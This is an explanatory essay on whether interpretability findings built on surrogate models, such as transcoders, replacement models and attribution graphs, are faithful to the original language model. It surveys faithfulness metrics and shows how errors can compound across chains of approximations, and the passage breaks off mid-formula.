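# How Faithful Are Interpretability Explanations Built on Surrogate Models?

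## What does it mean to explain a model through a surrogate?

In machine learning, a surrogate is a model that researchers analyse in place of the one they want to understand, called the original model, usually because people can read the surrogate but not the original. For example, an auditor studying a credit-scoring network with millions of parameters might fit a short decision tree that gives nearly the same scores, and then study the tree. Researchers do something similar with large language models. Much of what they report about the inside of these models comes from surrogates, including the claim that one model picks a rhyme before it writes the line.

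An explanation built on a surrogate primarily explains the surrogate. It applies to the original model only to the extent that the two work alike. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) compare the practice to the use of model organisms in biology, where scientists study one organism and draw conclusions about a similar one that is harder to study. They add that people often question the assumption of similarity but seldom test it. That criticism is a little unfair to interpretability research, where the builders of the best-known surrogates have published tests of them, with mixed results.

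### Inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At each token position it keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream. The vector starts out as a representation of the token alone, and every layer adds something to it. Part of the addition comes from attention, which moves information between positions, so that whatever the model has computed at one word becomes available at a later one. The rest comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately, through a layer of simple units known as neurons. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then

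$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. (The formula leaves out normalization, a rescaling of the vector before each component.) After the last layer the model converts the vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a token with a higher logit is more probable as the next word.

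Because the components only add to the stream, a researcher can replace one MLP with something else that accepts the same input and produces the same kind of output, then run the rest of the network as before. Many surrogates depend on this.

Reading an MLP neuron by neuron mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents many more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions, so it has to spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can end up with mixed roles even when the model has enough room for every concept.

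Researchers have largely stopped treating neurons as the unit of explanation. Instead, they train a second network to re-describe the original model's activity in terms of features, which are learned units that are active on few inputs and often correspond to a concept people can name, such as "Texas" or "a word that rhymes with *grab it*". A circuit is a set of features or other components, together with the connections through which they jointly produce some behaviour. Because these features belong to the second network, unlike neurons, which belong to the original model, a circuit made of features already describes a surrogate.

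### What can stand in for a model

The surrogates in use differ a good deal.

- A transcoder is a wide network with few active features that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, and a replacement model is the original with transcoder features in place of every MLP.
- A linear or low-dimensional approximation keeps only the simplest part of the original's behaviour, for example by fitting a straight-line model around one input, as the popular method LIME does.
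- A distilled student is a smaller or simpler model that learns from the original's outputs instead of from the true answers.
- A different open model can stand in for a closed one when outsiders have no access to the closed model's internals.

Surrogates also differ in how much of the original model they retain, and the less they retain, the fewer places there are to check one against the other. A replacement model keeps the original's attention layers and residual stream, so researchers can compare the two at every layer. A student model may share nothing with its teacher except its answers. An open model used in place of a closed one was never fitted to it, so any likeness between them comes from similar training.

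### From a network to a sentence

A published finding about a model can depend on several surrogates in a row. A well-documented example is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". It might have reached the answer in two steps, as a person would, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. To find out, the researchers used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which involves seven substitutions.

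1. Transcoder features replace the neurons of the MLPs. The version here is a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and may write to that layer and all later ones. The one for Haiku had 30 million features. Training pushed it to match each MLP's output while keeping few features active at a time.

2. The replacement model takes the place of the original. Attention works as before, but every MLP output is now the transcoder's reconstruction of it, and each layer therefore receives input that the layers before it have already got slightly wrong. With their largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. (They had kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the easy ones don't count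 towards that half.)

3. A local replacement model, valid for a single prompt, takes the place of the general one. The researchers freeze attention patterns and normalization at the values they had when the original processed this prompt, and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at each layer. All activations and logits now match the original exactly.

4. An attribution graph replaces the local replacement model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the candidate outputs, and the error nodes, which stand for the added-back remainders. Its edges are the linear effects of one node on another. Nothing leads into an error node, since nobody knows what produced it. And because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but gives no reason why it moved.

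5. A pruned graph replaces the full one, whose edges can number in the millions. An algorithm drops the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. At the default setting this cuts the number of nodes about tenfold, while the share of the behaviour that the graph accounts for falls by 20%. What remains can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

6. Labelled groups replace single features. A researcher looks at the texts on which a feature is active, gives it a name, and merges features that play the same part on this prompt. In another of the examples, a made-up acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only its first letter mattered there, so the three became one group. Ameisen and colleagues did this by hand, having found no automatic grouping that was good enough. In the Dallas case the groups have names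 like "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

7. A sentence replaces the diagram. In the paper it reads that the model "performs genuine two-step reasoning internally", alongside some shortcut reasoning.

The match at step 3 is exact because the researchers added the missing remainders back in. It would be exact however bad the transcoder was, so it isn't strong evidence that the surrogate is faithful. Ameisen and colleagues say the match doesn't guarantee that the surrogate uses the same mechanisms as the model, and compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

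Lindsey and colleagues write that the graph shows the *replacement model* performing multi-hop reasoning, but their broader claim is about Claude. They rely on experiments on Claude itself to justify the step from the first claim to the second. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the "say a capital" features hardly changed, as expected from the graph. When they then suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". They acknowledge that without such experiments, an attribution graph yields only hypotheses about the original model.

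The Dallas prompt is also one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

### Equal outputs, different procedures

Many different algorithms can sort a list and produce the same result. Olah (2025) uses this example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* to explain the central problem with surrogates. Even if a transcoder produces the same outputs as the MLP it replaces, we need a reason to believe that it learned the same algorithm.

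Two programs can have the same input, the same output and the same intermediate state, and still work differently. For example, bubble sort and merge sort both turn the list 3, 1, 4, 2 into 1, 2, 3, 4. Bubble sort goes through the list from left to right, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. After one pass, the largest number is at the end and the list reads 1, 3, 2, 4. Merge sort sorts each half separately and then merges the halves. Just before the merge, its list also reads 1, 3, 2, 4. If we change the last number to 0 at this point, the two programs give different results. Bubble sort doesn't check the last place again, so it ends with 1, 2, 3, 0. Merge sort still has to merge the halves 1, 3 and 2, 0, so it ends with 1, 2, 0, 3.

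These two mechanisms give the right answer for every list, so no test of inputs and outputs alone can distinguish them. Interfering partway through the computation distinguishes them immediately, which is why researchers who want to compare mechanisms perturb the inside of a network.

The sorting example also offers some support for transcoders. Olah notes that if two sorting programs had to have the same memory contents after every step, they would probably have to be the same program. A replacement model partly meets that condition, because its transcoders are trained to match the original model at each layer, not only at the end. A transcoder could still compute a layer's output differently from the original, and Olah builds a toy case in which one does.

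This problem was smaller for sparse autoencoders, which researchers mostly used before transcoders. A sparse autoencoder re-describes the activity at one place in the network without trying to predict the result of a computation. In Olah's account, a poor description of that kind may be awkward to work with, but it doesn't mislead about what the activity contains. A transcoder models a step of computation, so it can produce the right output for the wrong reason. Olah admits to having underappreciated how large a change the switch to transcoders was when the field made it.

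In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) raised an earlier form of this worry about simpler models. She argued that a second model used to explain the original must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original completely, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't be sure whether it is right in a given case. Anyone looking for a fault also has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

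Rudin's main example, though, concerns a surrogate whose outputs may match the original model's. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that race correlates with age and criminal history in the data. A linear model could therefore use race to imitate predictions that COMPAS makes without it. This argument doesn't rule out that COMPAS uses race, but it does show that the linear model can't settle the question.

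Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, summarize the objection as a warning that approximate surrogates add their own opacity and possible error. Their survey distinguishes these surrogates, which need to match the original model only on a finite set of examples, from surrogates that reproduce it exactly. For example, a single decision tree can exactly reproduce an ensemble of trees. Rudin's remedy was to build interpretable models from the start. Barez and colleagues expect after-the-fact analysis of language models to stay important for some time, because companies still deploy conventional, uninterpretable systems. The objection therefore applies fully to these systems, but Rudin's remedy is mostly unavailable for them.

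### Three claims a surrogate may support

"The surrogate is faithful" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

Explaining a model through a surrogate can mean that the surrogate gives the same outputs as the original on some set of inputs, which is called output fidelity. Output fidelity is enough to predict the original's answers to similar inputs, and the 50% figure for the replacement model measures it.

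Explaining a model through a surrogate can mean using a surrogate that responds to interventions as the original model does. If someone removes a sentence from the prompt, or suppresses a feature halfway through the computation, both outputs shift in the same way. Someone who wants to know what the original's answer depends on, or what would change it, needs a surrogate of this kind.

Faithfulness can also mean that the surrogate goes through the same internal steps as the model. This is mechanistic faithfulness, and a sentence like the one about two-step reasoning claims it. Researchers can't observe it directly, so Ameisen and colleagues perturb both models and treat similar results as evidence that the mechanisms agree. The strength of that evidence depends on where they intervene. Changing the input list, for example, can't distinguish the two sorting programs, because they respond identically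 to every change even though they follow different steps.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) describe a similar ladder of comparisons for cases where an open model stands in for a closed one. They ask whether the two models make similar predictions, whether deleting the same piece of the prompt changes those predictions by similar amounts, and whether the deletion changes the models' internals in similar ways. The first two comparisons need only the probabilities that some companies release along with their models' answers. The third needs access to both models' internals, so it can't be made when one model is closed. Even without that comparison, they found that models that give the same answer often differ in which parts of the prompt led to it.

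Two models that share their internal steps will also share their outputs and their responses to matching interventions. Matching outputs and responses don't guarantee the same internal steps, but the evidence is usually of this kind because outputs are easier to compare than mechanisms. The Dallas experiments provide better evidence than a comparison of outputs, because the researchers made the swap inside Claude and Claude itself produced "Sacramento". If the transcoder had been a bad description of the computation, Claude probably wouldn't have produced the predicted answer. But the "Texas" that the researchers suppressed was a group of transcoder features, which people had chosen and named by looking at a surrogate. Šekrst and Geld conclude that intervening on the original model reduces the dependence on the surrogate without removing it, which seems right.

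## How is faithfulness measured, and what does each measure miss?

Suppose one part of a network multiplies two numbers, and a researcher fits a surrogate that adds them. Both return 4 when given 2 and 2, but when given 2 and 3, the original returns 6 and the surrogate returns 5. The surrogate is wrong about the mechanism, yet it would get a perfect score on several standard measures of faithfulness if the researcher tested it only on 2 and 2.

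Most measures in use compare outputs, and a few compare responses to interventions.

### Comparing outputs

The usual score for a transcoder is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If $y$ is the MLP's output, $\hat y$ the transcoder's reconstruction of it, and $\bar y$ the MLP's average output, then

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\hat y\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\bar y\|^2}.$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the transcoder does no better than guessing the average every time. FVU measures output fidelity, but only for one component of the model, and it treats all variance as equally important. Suppose the output has two coordinates with variances of 99 and 1, and only the second affects the next token. A transcoder that copies the first and replaces the second with its average gets an FVU of 0.01, but loses all the information that affects the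 next token. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different function, which would show up only on unusual inputs.

Top-1 agreement compares whole models. It is the share of prompts on which the surrogate's most likely next token is also the original's:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_v P_i(v)=\arg\max_v Q_i(v)\big],$$

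where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the probabilities that the original and the surrogate give to each token $v$ after prompt $i$. This too is output fidelity, and a coarse version of it. If the original gives "yes" 51% and "no" 49%, and the surrogate gives "yes" 99% and "no" 1%, they agree. They also write the same answer under greedy decoding, which means always taking the most likely token. But if the models draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots commonly do, the original answers "no" about half the time and the surrogate once in a hundred times.

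Top-1 agreement can also be too strict. If the original model slightly favors "yes" and the surrogate gives "yes" 49% and "no" 51%, their outputs are almost identical, but the measure counts a miss. Some of the replacement model's misses on the test where it reached 50% agreement may be near ties like this, because that test left out the easy prompts.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses the whole distribution:

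$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

KL divergence is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, it is about 1.57 for the overconfident surrogate and 0.0008 for the near tie, so it correctly scores the overconfident surrogate as less faithful. However, it becomes infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to a token that the original considers possible. In theory, language models never give a token exactly zero probability, but computers round very small numbers down to zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, had this problem with the small model Pythia-160M and reported other metrics instead.

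Researchers normally average the KL divergence over many prompts, which can hide a rare difference. If the original model has a hidden trigger that appears in one prompt in 100,000 and the surrogate lacks it, a divergence of 10 on that prompt adds only 0.0001 to the average. Even a divergence of 0 on every prompt would establish only output fidelity, as with the two sorting programs.

### Agreement on a single prompt

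A circuit can also serve as a surrogate. Researchers keep the connections in the circuit, freeze all the others, and check how much of some behaviour survives. Wu and colleagues do this with pairs of prompts such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". Let $Q_M$ be how far the original model's preference for singular over plural verbs moves when the input changes from the second prompt to the first. Let $Q_S$ be the same quantity for the circuit, with every other connection fixed at its value for the second prompt. Faithfulness is then $Q_S/Q_M$, and unfaithfulness is

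$$U=\left|1-\frac{Q_S}{Q_M}\right|.$$

$U$ can rise as a circuit grows, even though a larger circuit contains more of the original model. On one sentence, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit of 31 connections in GPT-2 small had a $U$ of 0.267. When they enlarged the circuit, $U$ rose to around 80.

This happens partly because a single prompt tests a function at only one point, where a crude surrogate can be exactly right by accident. If the true function multiplies two numbers, the surrogate that adds them has no error on 2 and 2. A much better surrogate, which multiplies them and then adds 0.1, is off by 0.1 on every input, including 2 and 2. So agreement on one sample can get worse as the surrogate gets closer to the true function.

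The jump is also large because dividing by $Q_M$ turns a small discrepancy into a very large one when $Q_M$ is close to zero. Wu and colleagues found the most extreme values of $U$ mainly on sentences where the original model's preference hardly changed. The plain difference between $Q_S$ and $Q_M$ tended to be smaller on those sentences than elsewhere, so they consider the extreme values mostly harmless.

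They suggest two repairs. For a single sample, they take the worst $U$ among circuits of the given size and all larger ones, so a chance crossing no longer counts. For many samples, they prefer to sum the $Q_S$ and the $Q_M$ separately and divide only at the end. This stops a few tiny denominators from dominating, but it also lets errors cancel. If $Q_M$ is 1 on each of two sentences, and the circuit gives 2 on one and 0 on the other, the combined unfaithfulness is 0 although the circuit is wrong both times. $U$ also compares outputs, and Wu and colleagues call it "only a crude surrogate for the genuine notion", by which they mean agreement between algorithms.

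### Scoring an attribution graph

Comparing outputs is no help with an attribution graph, whose underlying local replacement model matches the original exactly. Ameisen and colleagues ask instead how much of the graph's influence on the output comes from error nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and adding up paths of every length gives

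$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I.$$

The replacement score is the total influence of the prompt's tokens on the output, $R=\sum_e B_{\mathrm{out},e}$, where $e$ runs over the token nodes. $R$ is also the probability that a random walk ends at a token rather than an error node, if the walk starts at the output and moves backwards, picking each edge with a probability equal to its share.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time:

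$$C=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,(1-\epsilon_t)}{\sum_t w_t},$$

where $w_t$ is node $t$'s influence on the output and $\epsilon_t$ is the share of its input that comes from error nodes. Take a chain of four steps from token to output, in which every node gets 20% of its input from an error node. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is $0.8^4$, or about 0.41. The difference matters in practice. On one test prompt, a cross-layer and a per-layer transcoder had almost the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78), while their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

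Both scores measure output fidelity at each layer on a single prompt. They measure how much of the computation the features account for, but not whether that account is correct. If the adding surrogate replaces the multiplying MLP on a prompt with 2 and 2, both produce 4, so there is no error and both scores are 1, even though the graph shows an addition that the MLP never performed.

### Comparing responses

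To get beyond outputs, a researcher can change something inside both models and compare what happens. Let $\Delta_M$ be the resulting change in the original's activations at some later layer, and $\Delta_S$ the change in the surrogate's. Perturbation agreement has two parts, one for direction and one for size:

$$\cos(\Delta_M,\Delta_S)=\frac{\Delta_M\cdot\Delta_S}{\|\Delta_M\|\,\|\Delta_S\|},\qquad \mathrm{NMSE}=\frac{\|\Delta_M-\Delta_S\|^2}{\|\Delta_M\|^2}.$$

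We need both cosine similarity and normalized error, because cosine similarity ignores the size of a change. If the original model multiplies two inputs and the surrogate adds them, changing the inputs from 2 and 2 to 3 and 3 raises the original's output by 5 and the surrogate's by 2. The cosine is 1, but the normalized error is 0.36. Ameisen and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.8 and an error of about 0.4 one layer after the perturbation, and worse results in later layers. They kept attention frozen in both models, so the comparison leaves out any effect the perturbation would have had by changing where the original attends.

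This measure tests responses to interventions, but some successes are weak evidence of faithfulness. Suppose the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, and a researcher suppresses A in the original model and sees B weaken. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this result is nearly automatic when attention is frozen. The intervention changes the residual stream along A's output direction, the researcher reads B along its input direction, and the edge is little more than the overlap between the two. A better test is whether B's weakening then affects a third feature, and the output, as the graph predicts. By that reasoning, the weakening of "Texas" in the Dallas experiment is weaker evidence than Claude's switch to "Sacramento".

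Jacobian alignment tests every sufficiently small perturbation of a layer's input at once. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives $J_{ij}=\partial y_i/\partial x_j$, which records how much each output moves when each input moves slightly. The score is the cosine similarity between the original's Jacobian and the surrogate's, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers (the Frobenius cosine):

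$$\frac{\sum_{ij}J^M_{ij}J^S_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}(J^M_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}(J^S_{ij})^2}}.$$

Comparing derivatives by cosine similarity can expose a transcoder that has the right outputs for the wrong reasons, but a high score doesn't rule one out. Multiplication and addition both give 4 for inputs 2 and 2, and their derivatives there, (2, 2) and (1, 1), have a cosine similarity of 1. For inputs 2 and 3, it is still 0.98. Large entries can also hide errors in small ones. If the original's two outputs respond to their own inputs with strengths 10 and 1, and the surrogate's with strengths 10 and −1, the similarity is 0.98 even though the surrogate's second response has the wrong sign.

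### Matching causal models

Causal abstraction is the closest thing the field has to a formal definition of "the same steps, described more simply". A simple causal model abstracts a detailed one if matching interventions on the two always have matching effects. For neural networks, a common test is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The researcher picks a variable $m$ in the simple model $S$, says which part of the original $M$ corresponds to it, and runs both models on a source input $s$. Then the researcher runs both on a different input $b$, but overwrites $m$ in each model with the value it had in that model's own run on $s$. IIA is the share of pairs for which the outputs agree:

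$$\mathrm{IIA}=\Pr_{b,s}\big[M(b;\,m\leftarrow m_M(s))=S(b;\,m\leftarrow m_S(s))\big].$$

IIA tests responses to interventions inside the model, and people often read a high score as evidence about its internal steps. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) explains why even a perfect score isn't enough evidence. IIA checks only the output, so the variables in between can be wrong. It also copies whatever value the original had, without requiring a full account of what each value means in the simple model.

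One of their test cases makes this concrete. The original doubles its input and then adds 3, so $m=2x$ and $z=m+3$. The false explanation has $m=3x$ and $z=\tfrac{2}{3}m+3$. Take a source input of 5. In the original $m$ becomes 10 and the output is 13; in the explanation $m$ becomes 15 and the output is again 13. Every possible swap agrees, and IIA is perfect. But if we set $m$ to 6 in both, the original gives 9 and the explanation gives 7. (One could reply that the explanation merely measures $m$ in different units. That is true, but then its author has to state the conversion, and IIA doesn't ask for one.)

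Méloux and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). It needs a map $\tau$ that translates states of the original, and interventions on it, into those of the explanation. For an intervention $\mu$ on the original and its translation $\nu=\tau(\mu)$,

$$\mathrm{CAE}=\mathbb{E}_{\mu,u}\Big[D\big(S(Y\mid \mathrm{do}(\nu)),\;\tau(M(Y\mid u,\mathrm{do}(\mu)))\big)\Big],$$

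where $Y$ is the set of variables under comparison, $D$ is a distance, $u$ stands for the original's inputs and random noise, and "do" means setting variables by force. $Y$ can include intermediate variables as well as outputs. The researcher can draw interventions on the original and translate them upwards, as here, or start from the explanation and find matching interventions on the original.

CAE is unusual in also testing what the explanation leaves out. Any explanation of a large system omits most of the system's parts, which implies that they don't matter for the behaviour in question. CAE tests this by sometimes overwriting the omitted parts with noise while leaving the explanation unchanged. If the original system's behaviour shifts, the error goes up.

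### A benchmark with known answers

To find out which measures work, Méloux and colleagues needed systems whose correct explanation is beyond dispute. They simulated ten:

- a gas of particles, which the ideal gas law or the van der Waals equation explains
- predators and prey
- heat spreading in one dimension and in two (two systems)
- a magnet
- a gene network
- a circuit that adds two-bit numbers
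- a transistor circuit
- the 6502, an old microprocessor
- a small transformer that a compiler had built from a known ranking program

For each system, they wrote the map between the detailed system and its explanation by hand, then made broken versions. For example, they replaced one logical operation with another, reversed the gene network's rule, and fixed one bit of the processor's main register at 0.

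Méloux and colleagues then tried over thirty metrics from four families. Observational metrics, such as explained variance and KL divergence, compare outputs. Functional metrics compare how outputs change with inputs. Information-theoretic and representational metrics include tests of whether a simple classifier can recover the explanation's variables from the system's internal state. Causal metrics use interventions. To pass, a metric had to give an error of at most 0.10 to a correct explanation and at least 0.15 to a broken one. They chose these thresholds after seeing the scores, which is a little generous, but the causal abstraction metrics also scored best on a measure that needs no threshold. Several of the other metrics failed on correct explanations, and some rarely detected broken ones.

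Six smaller cases were harder. In each, the false explanation either fits everything one would observe without intervening or fails only under particular interventions. No observational, functional or information-theoretic metric consistently distinguished true explanations from false ones. The results for the causal abstraction metrics follow, where "partial CAE" is the version that leaves the omitted parts alone.

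| Original | False explanation | IIA | Partial CAE | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An omitted food supply scales the final number of prey | Starting populations alone determine the final ones | missed | missed | caught |
| $y$ is on if $m$ is on, or if exactly one of two omitted switches is on | $y$ depends only on $m$ | missed | missed | caught |
| $m=2x$, $z=m+3$ | $m=3x$, $z=\tfrac{2}{3}m+3$ | missed | caught | caught |
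| $m=2x+1$, $y=3x+2$ | $y$ comes from $m$: $y=1.5m+0.5$ | caught | caught | caught |
| $y$ turns on when $m$ is 2 or 3; ordinary inputs give only 0 or 2 | $y$ turns on when $m$ is 1, 2 or 3 | caught | caught | caught |
| $m=2x+1$, $y=1.5m+0.5$ | $y$ comes directly from $x$: $y=3x+2$ | missed | caught | caught |

The last two results for IIA are surprising. A swap can copy only values that actually occur, so in the earlier of the two cases it shouldn't easily reach the disputed value of 1. In the last case, swapping $m$ ought to expose the error at once. IIA's results here may therefore depend on how Méloux and colleagues implemented it. Its failure on the first two cases is easier to understand, because it never intervenes on the omitted parts.

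Perturbing what an explanation leaves out seems logically right to me, but most of the evidence for it comes from those two cases, which are small examples built to need it. In most of the ten larger systems, the explanation left out nothing that could be perturbed, so full and partial CAE were the same test.

In the fifth case, however, the added noise sometimes pushed the original into states it would never normally reach, which raised the error of the correct explanation and made the false one harder to pick out.

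About 30 interventions were enough to expose most of the broken explanations. The number needed depends on how rare the error is and hardly at all on the size of the network. Catching an explanation that is wrong on a fraction $p$ of cases takes on the order of $1/p$ interventions, so random testing will need millions of attempts to catch a surrogate that lacks a behaviour triggered by one prompt in a million.

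In the gas simulation, the scores depended heavily on the density at which the equations were tested. At low density, the ideal gas law had a CAE of about 0.02. Its error grew steadily as the density rose, while the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size of the particles and the attraction between them, stayed accurate up to higher densities. At high density, both failed almost completely. A single score therefore can't describe either equation's faithfulness to the gas, and the same is presumably true of a surrogate for a language model.

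CAE also takes the map $\tau$ as given. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a contrived enough map can make a bad explanation pass, and that their safeguards reduce this risk but don't remove it. In their benchmark, they knew the right map and wrote it down. For a language model, the map consists of learned features and the names people give them, which leaves much more room for choice.

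## If every step is faithful, is the whole chain faithful?

Measures such as the Causal Abstraction Error compare one surrogate with one original model, but interpretability researchers often build surrogates of surrogates. They replace the original model $M$ with $M'$, then simplify $M'$ into $M''$. The Dallas finding involved seven such replacements. Checking each model against the one before it is usually easier than checking the last against the first, so it matters whether small errors at every step guarantee a small error overall.

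The whole chain is faithful if every step is exact. If the steps are approximate, the guarantee holds only for some ways of measuring error, and KL divergence isn't one of them.

### Exact steps compose

The mathematics comes from research on causal models in general. A causal model in this sense is a set of equations that fix each variable's value, given the other variables and some random noise, plus a list of interventions that someone may carry out. Let $\tau$ translate states of $M$ into states of $M'$, and let $\omega$ translate interventions on $M$ into interventions on $M'$. According to Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, $M'$ is an exact transformation of $M$ if, for every intervention $i$ on the list,

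$$\tau\big(P_M^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\big)=P_{M'}^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}.$$

In words, intervening on $M$ and translating the result gives the same distribution as translating the intervention and carrying it out on $M'$. (They also require $\omega$ to cover every intervention on $M'$ and to preserve order. If one intervention on $M$ extends another by fixing more variables, their translations must be related in the same way.)

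Exact transformations compose, and the proof is short. If $\tau'$ and $\omega'$ do the same job between $M'$ and $M''$, then

$$\tau'\big(\tau(P_M^{\mathrm{do}(i)})\big)=\tau'\big(P_{M'}^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}\big)=P_{M''}^{\mathrm{do}(\omega'(\omega(i)))}.$$

So $M''$ is an exact transformation of $M$. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) proves an analogous result for a stricter notion of transformation.

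Whether a model is exact depends on the list of interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate this with cholesterol. Early experiments disagreed about whether raising total cholesterol increased or reduced heart disease. According to the consensus Rubenstein and colleagues cite, one component of the total (LDL) harms the heart and another (HDL) protects it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects. A model that represents cholesterol only by its total can't be exact for both diets. It might still be accurate if every diet on the list raised LDL and HDL in the same proportion.

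Researchers face the same problem when they merge transcoder features into a group. The edges of an attribution graph are linear effects. For linear models, Rubenstein and colleagues prove that replacing groups of variables with their averages is exact if every variable in a group has the same total effect on the next group. Suppose instead that a group has two features, with effects of 3 and 1. Raising either feature by 2 raises the group's average by 1, but the total effect on the next group is 6 for the first feature and 2 for the second.

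The two lists of interventions also have to match. If $M'$ is exact for interventions on single features, and $M''$ reproduces $M'$ exactly for interventions on whole groups, we can't conclude that $M''$ is faithful to the original model for either kind of intervention.

### Two small errors and a large one

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show how badly approximate steps can behave. Their example is a room with two air conditioners. Each has 100 settings, all equally likely, and the temperature $n$ runs from 1 to 100. In the original model $M$, the probability of temperature $n$ is proportional to

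- $1/n^2$ if both air conditioners are at 100
- $1/n^3$ if only the first one is at 100
- $1/100^n$ if the first one is at any other setting.

$M'$ leaves out the influence of the second air conditioner and averages over its settings. $M''$ leaves out the influence of the first one too. Rischel and Weichwald set both air conditioners to 100 and compare the temperatures that the three models predict. The KL divergence is 0.22 between $M$ and $M'$, and 0.39 between $M'$ and $M''$. The divergence between $M$ and $M''$ is 1.52, although anyone who approved both steps would probably expect at most 0.61, the sum of the other two.

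Their formulas give these predictions:

| | $M$ | $M'$ | $M''$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature above 1 | 39% | 17% | 1.2% |
| Temperature of 4 or more | 17% | 3.5% | 0.035% |

(The paper prints 0.01% where the table has 1.2%, apparently by mistake.)

KL divergence allows this because it is a weighted average of log ratios, and the weights come from only one of the two models. The total splits into

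$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,M'')=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,M')+\sum_n M(n)\ln\frac{M'(n)}{M''(n)}.$$

The last term contains the same log ratios as the divergence between $M'$ and $M''$, but it weights them by $M$ instead of $M'$, so it equals 1.30 rather than 0.39. Most of the difference comes from high temperatures. At 4 and above, $M'$ gives each temperature about a hundred times the probability that $M''$ does, a log ratio of 4.6. $M'$ predicts these temperatures only 3.5% of the time, so they add about 0.16 to the divergence. $M$ predicts them 17% of the time, so they add 0.77 to the last term.

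The comparison of $M''$ with $M'$ gave little weight to hot rooms because $M'$ had already lost most of them. The same could happen to a rare behaviour of a language model. If the first surrogate has lost most of the behaviour and the second loses the rest, the second will still match the first almost as well.

There is no limit to how large the gap can get. Rischel and Weichwald prove that both steps can have divergences below any positive number, however small, while the whole has a divergence above any number, however large. Their construction uses distributions whose tails shrink at different speeds. Let $P$, $Q$ and $R$ be proportional to $1/n^2$, $1/n^3$ and $1/2^n$ over all positive whole numbers. Whether each divergence is finite then depends on a simple sum:

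- $P$ to $Q$ depends on $\sum \ln n/n^2$, which is finite.
- $Q$ to $R$ depends on $\sum n/n^3=\sum 1/n^2$, which is finite.
- $P$ to $R$ depends on $\sum n/n^2=\sum 1/n$, which is infinite.

Mixing the distributions can bring the values for both steps as close to zero as we like while the value for the whole chain stays infinite. Cutting off the tails then makes that value finite, and it can be any size we choose.

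The gap does have a limit if $Q$ and $R$ never differ by more than a fixed ratio. Méloux and colleagues show that the whole exceeds the sum of the steps by at most

$$2\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)\,\max_n\left|\ln\frac{Q(n)}{R(n)}\right|,$$

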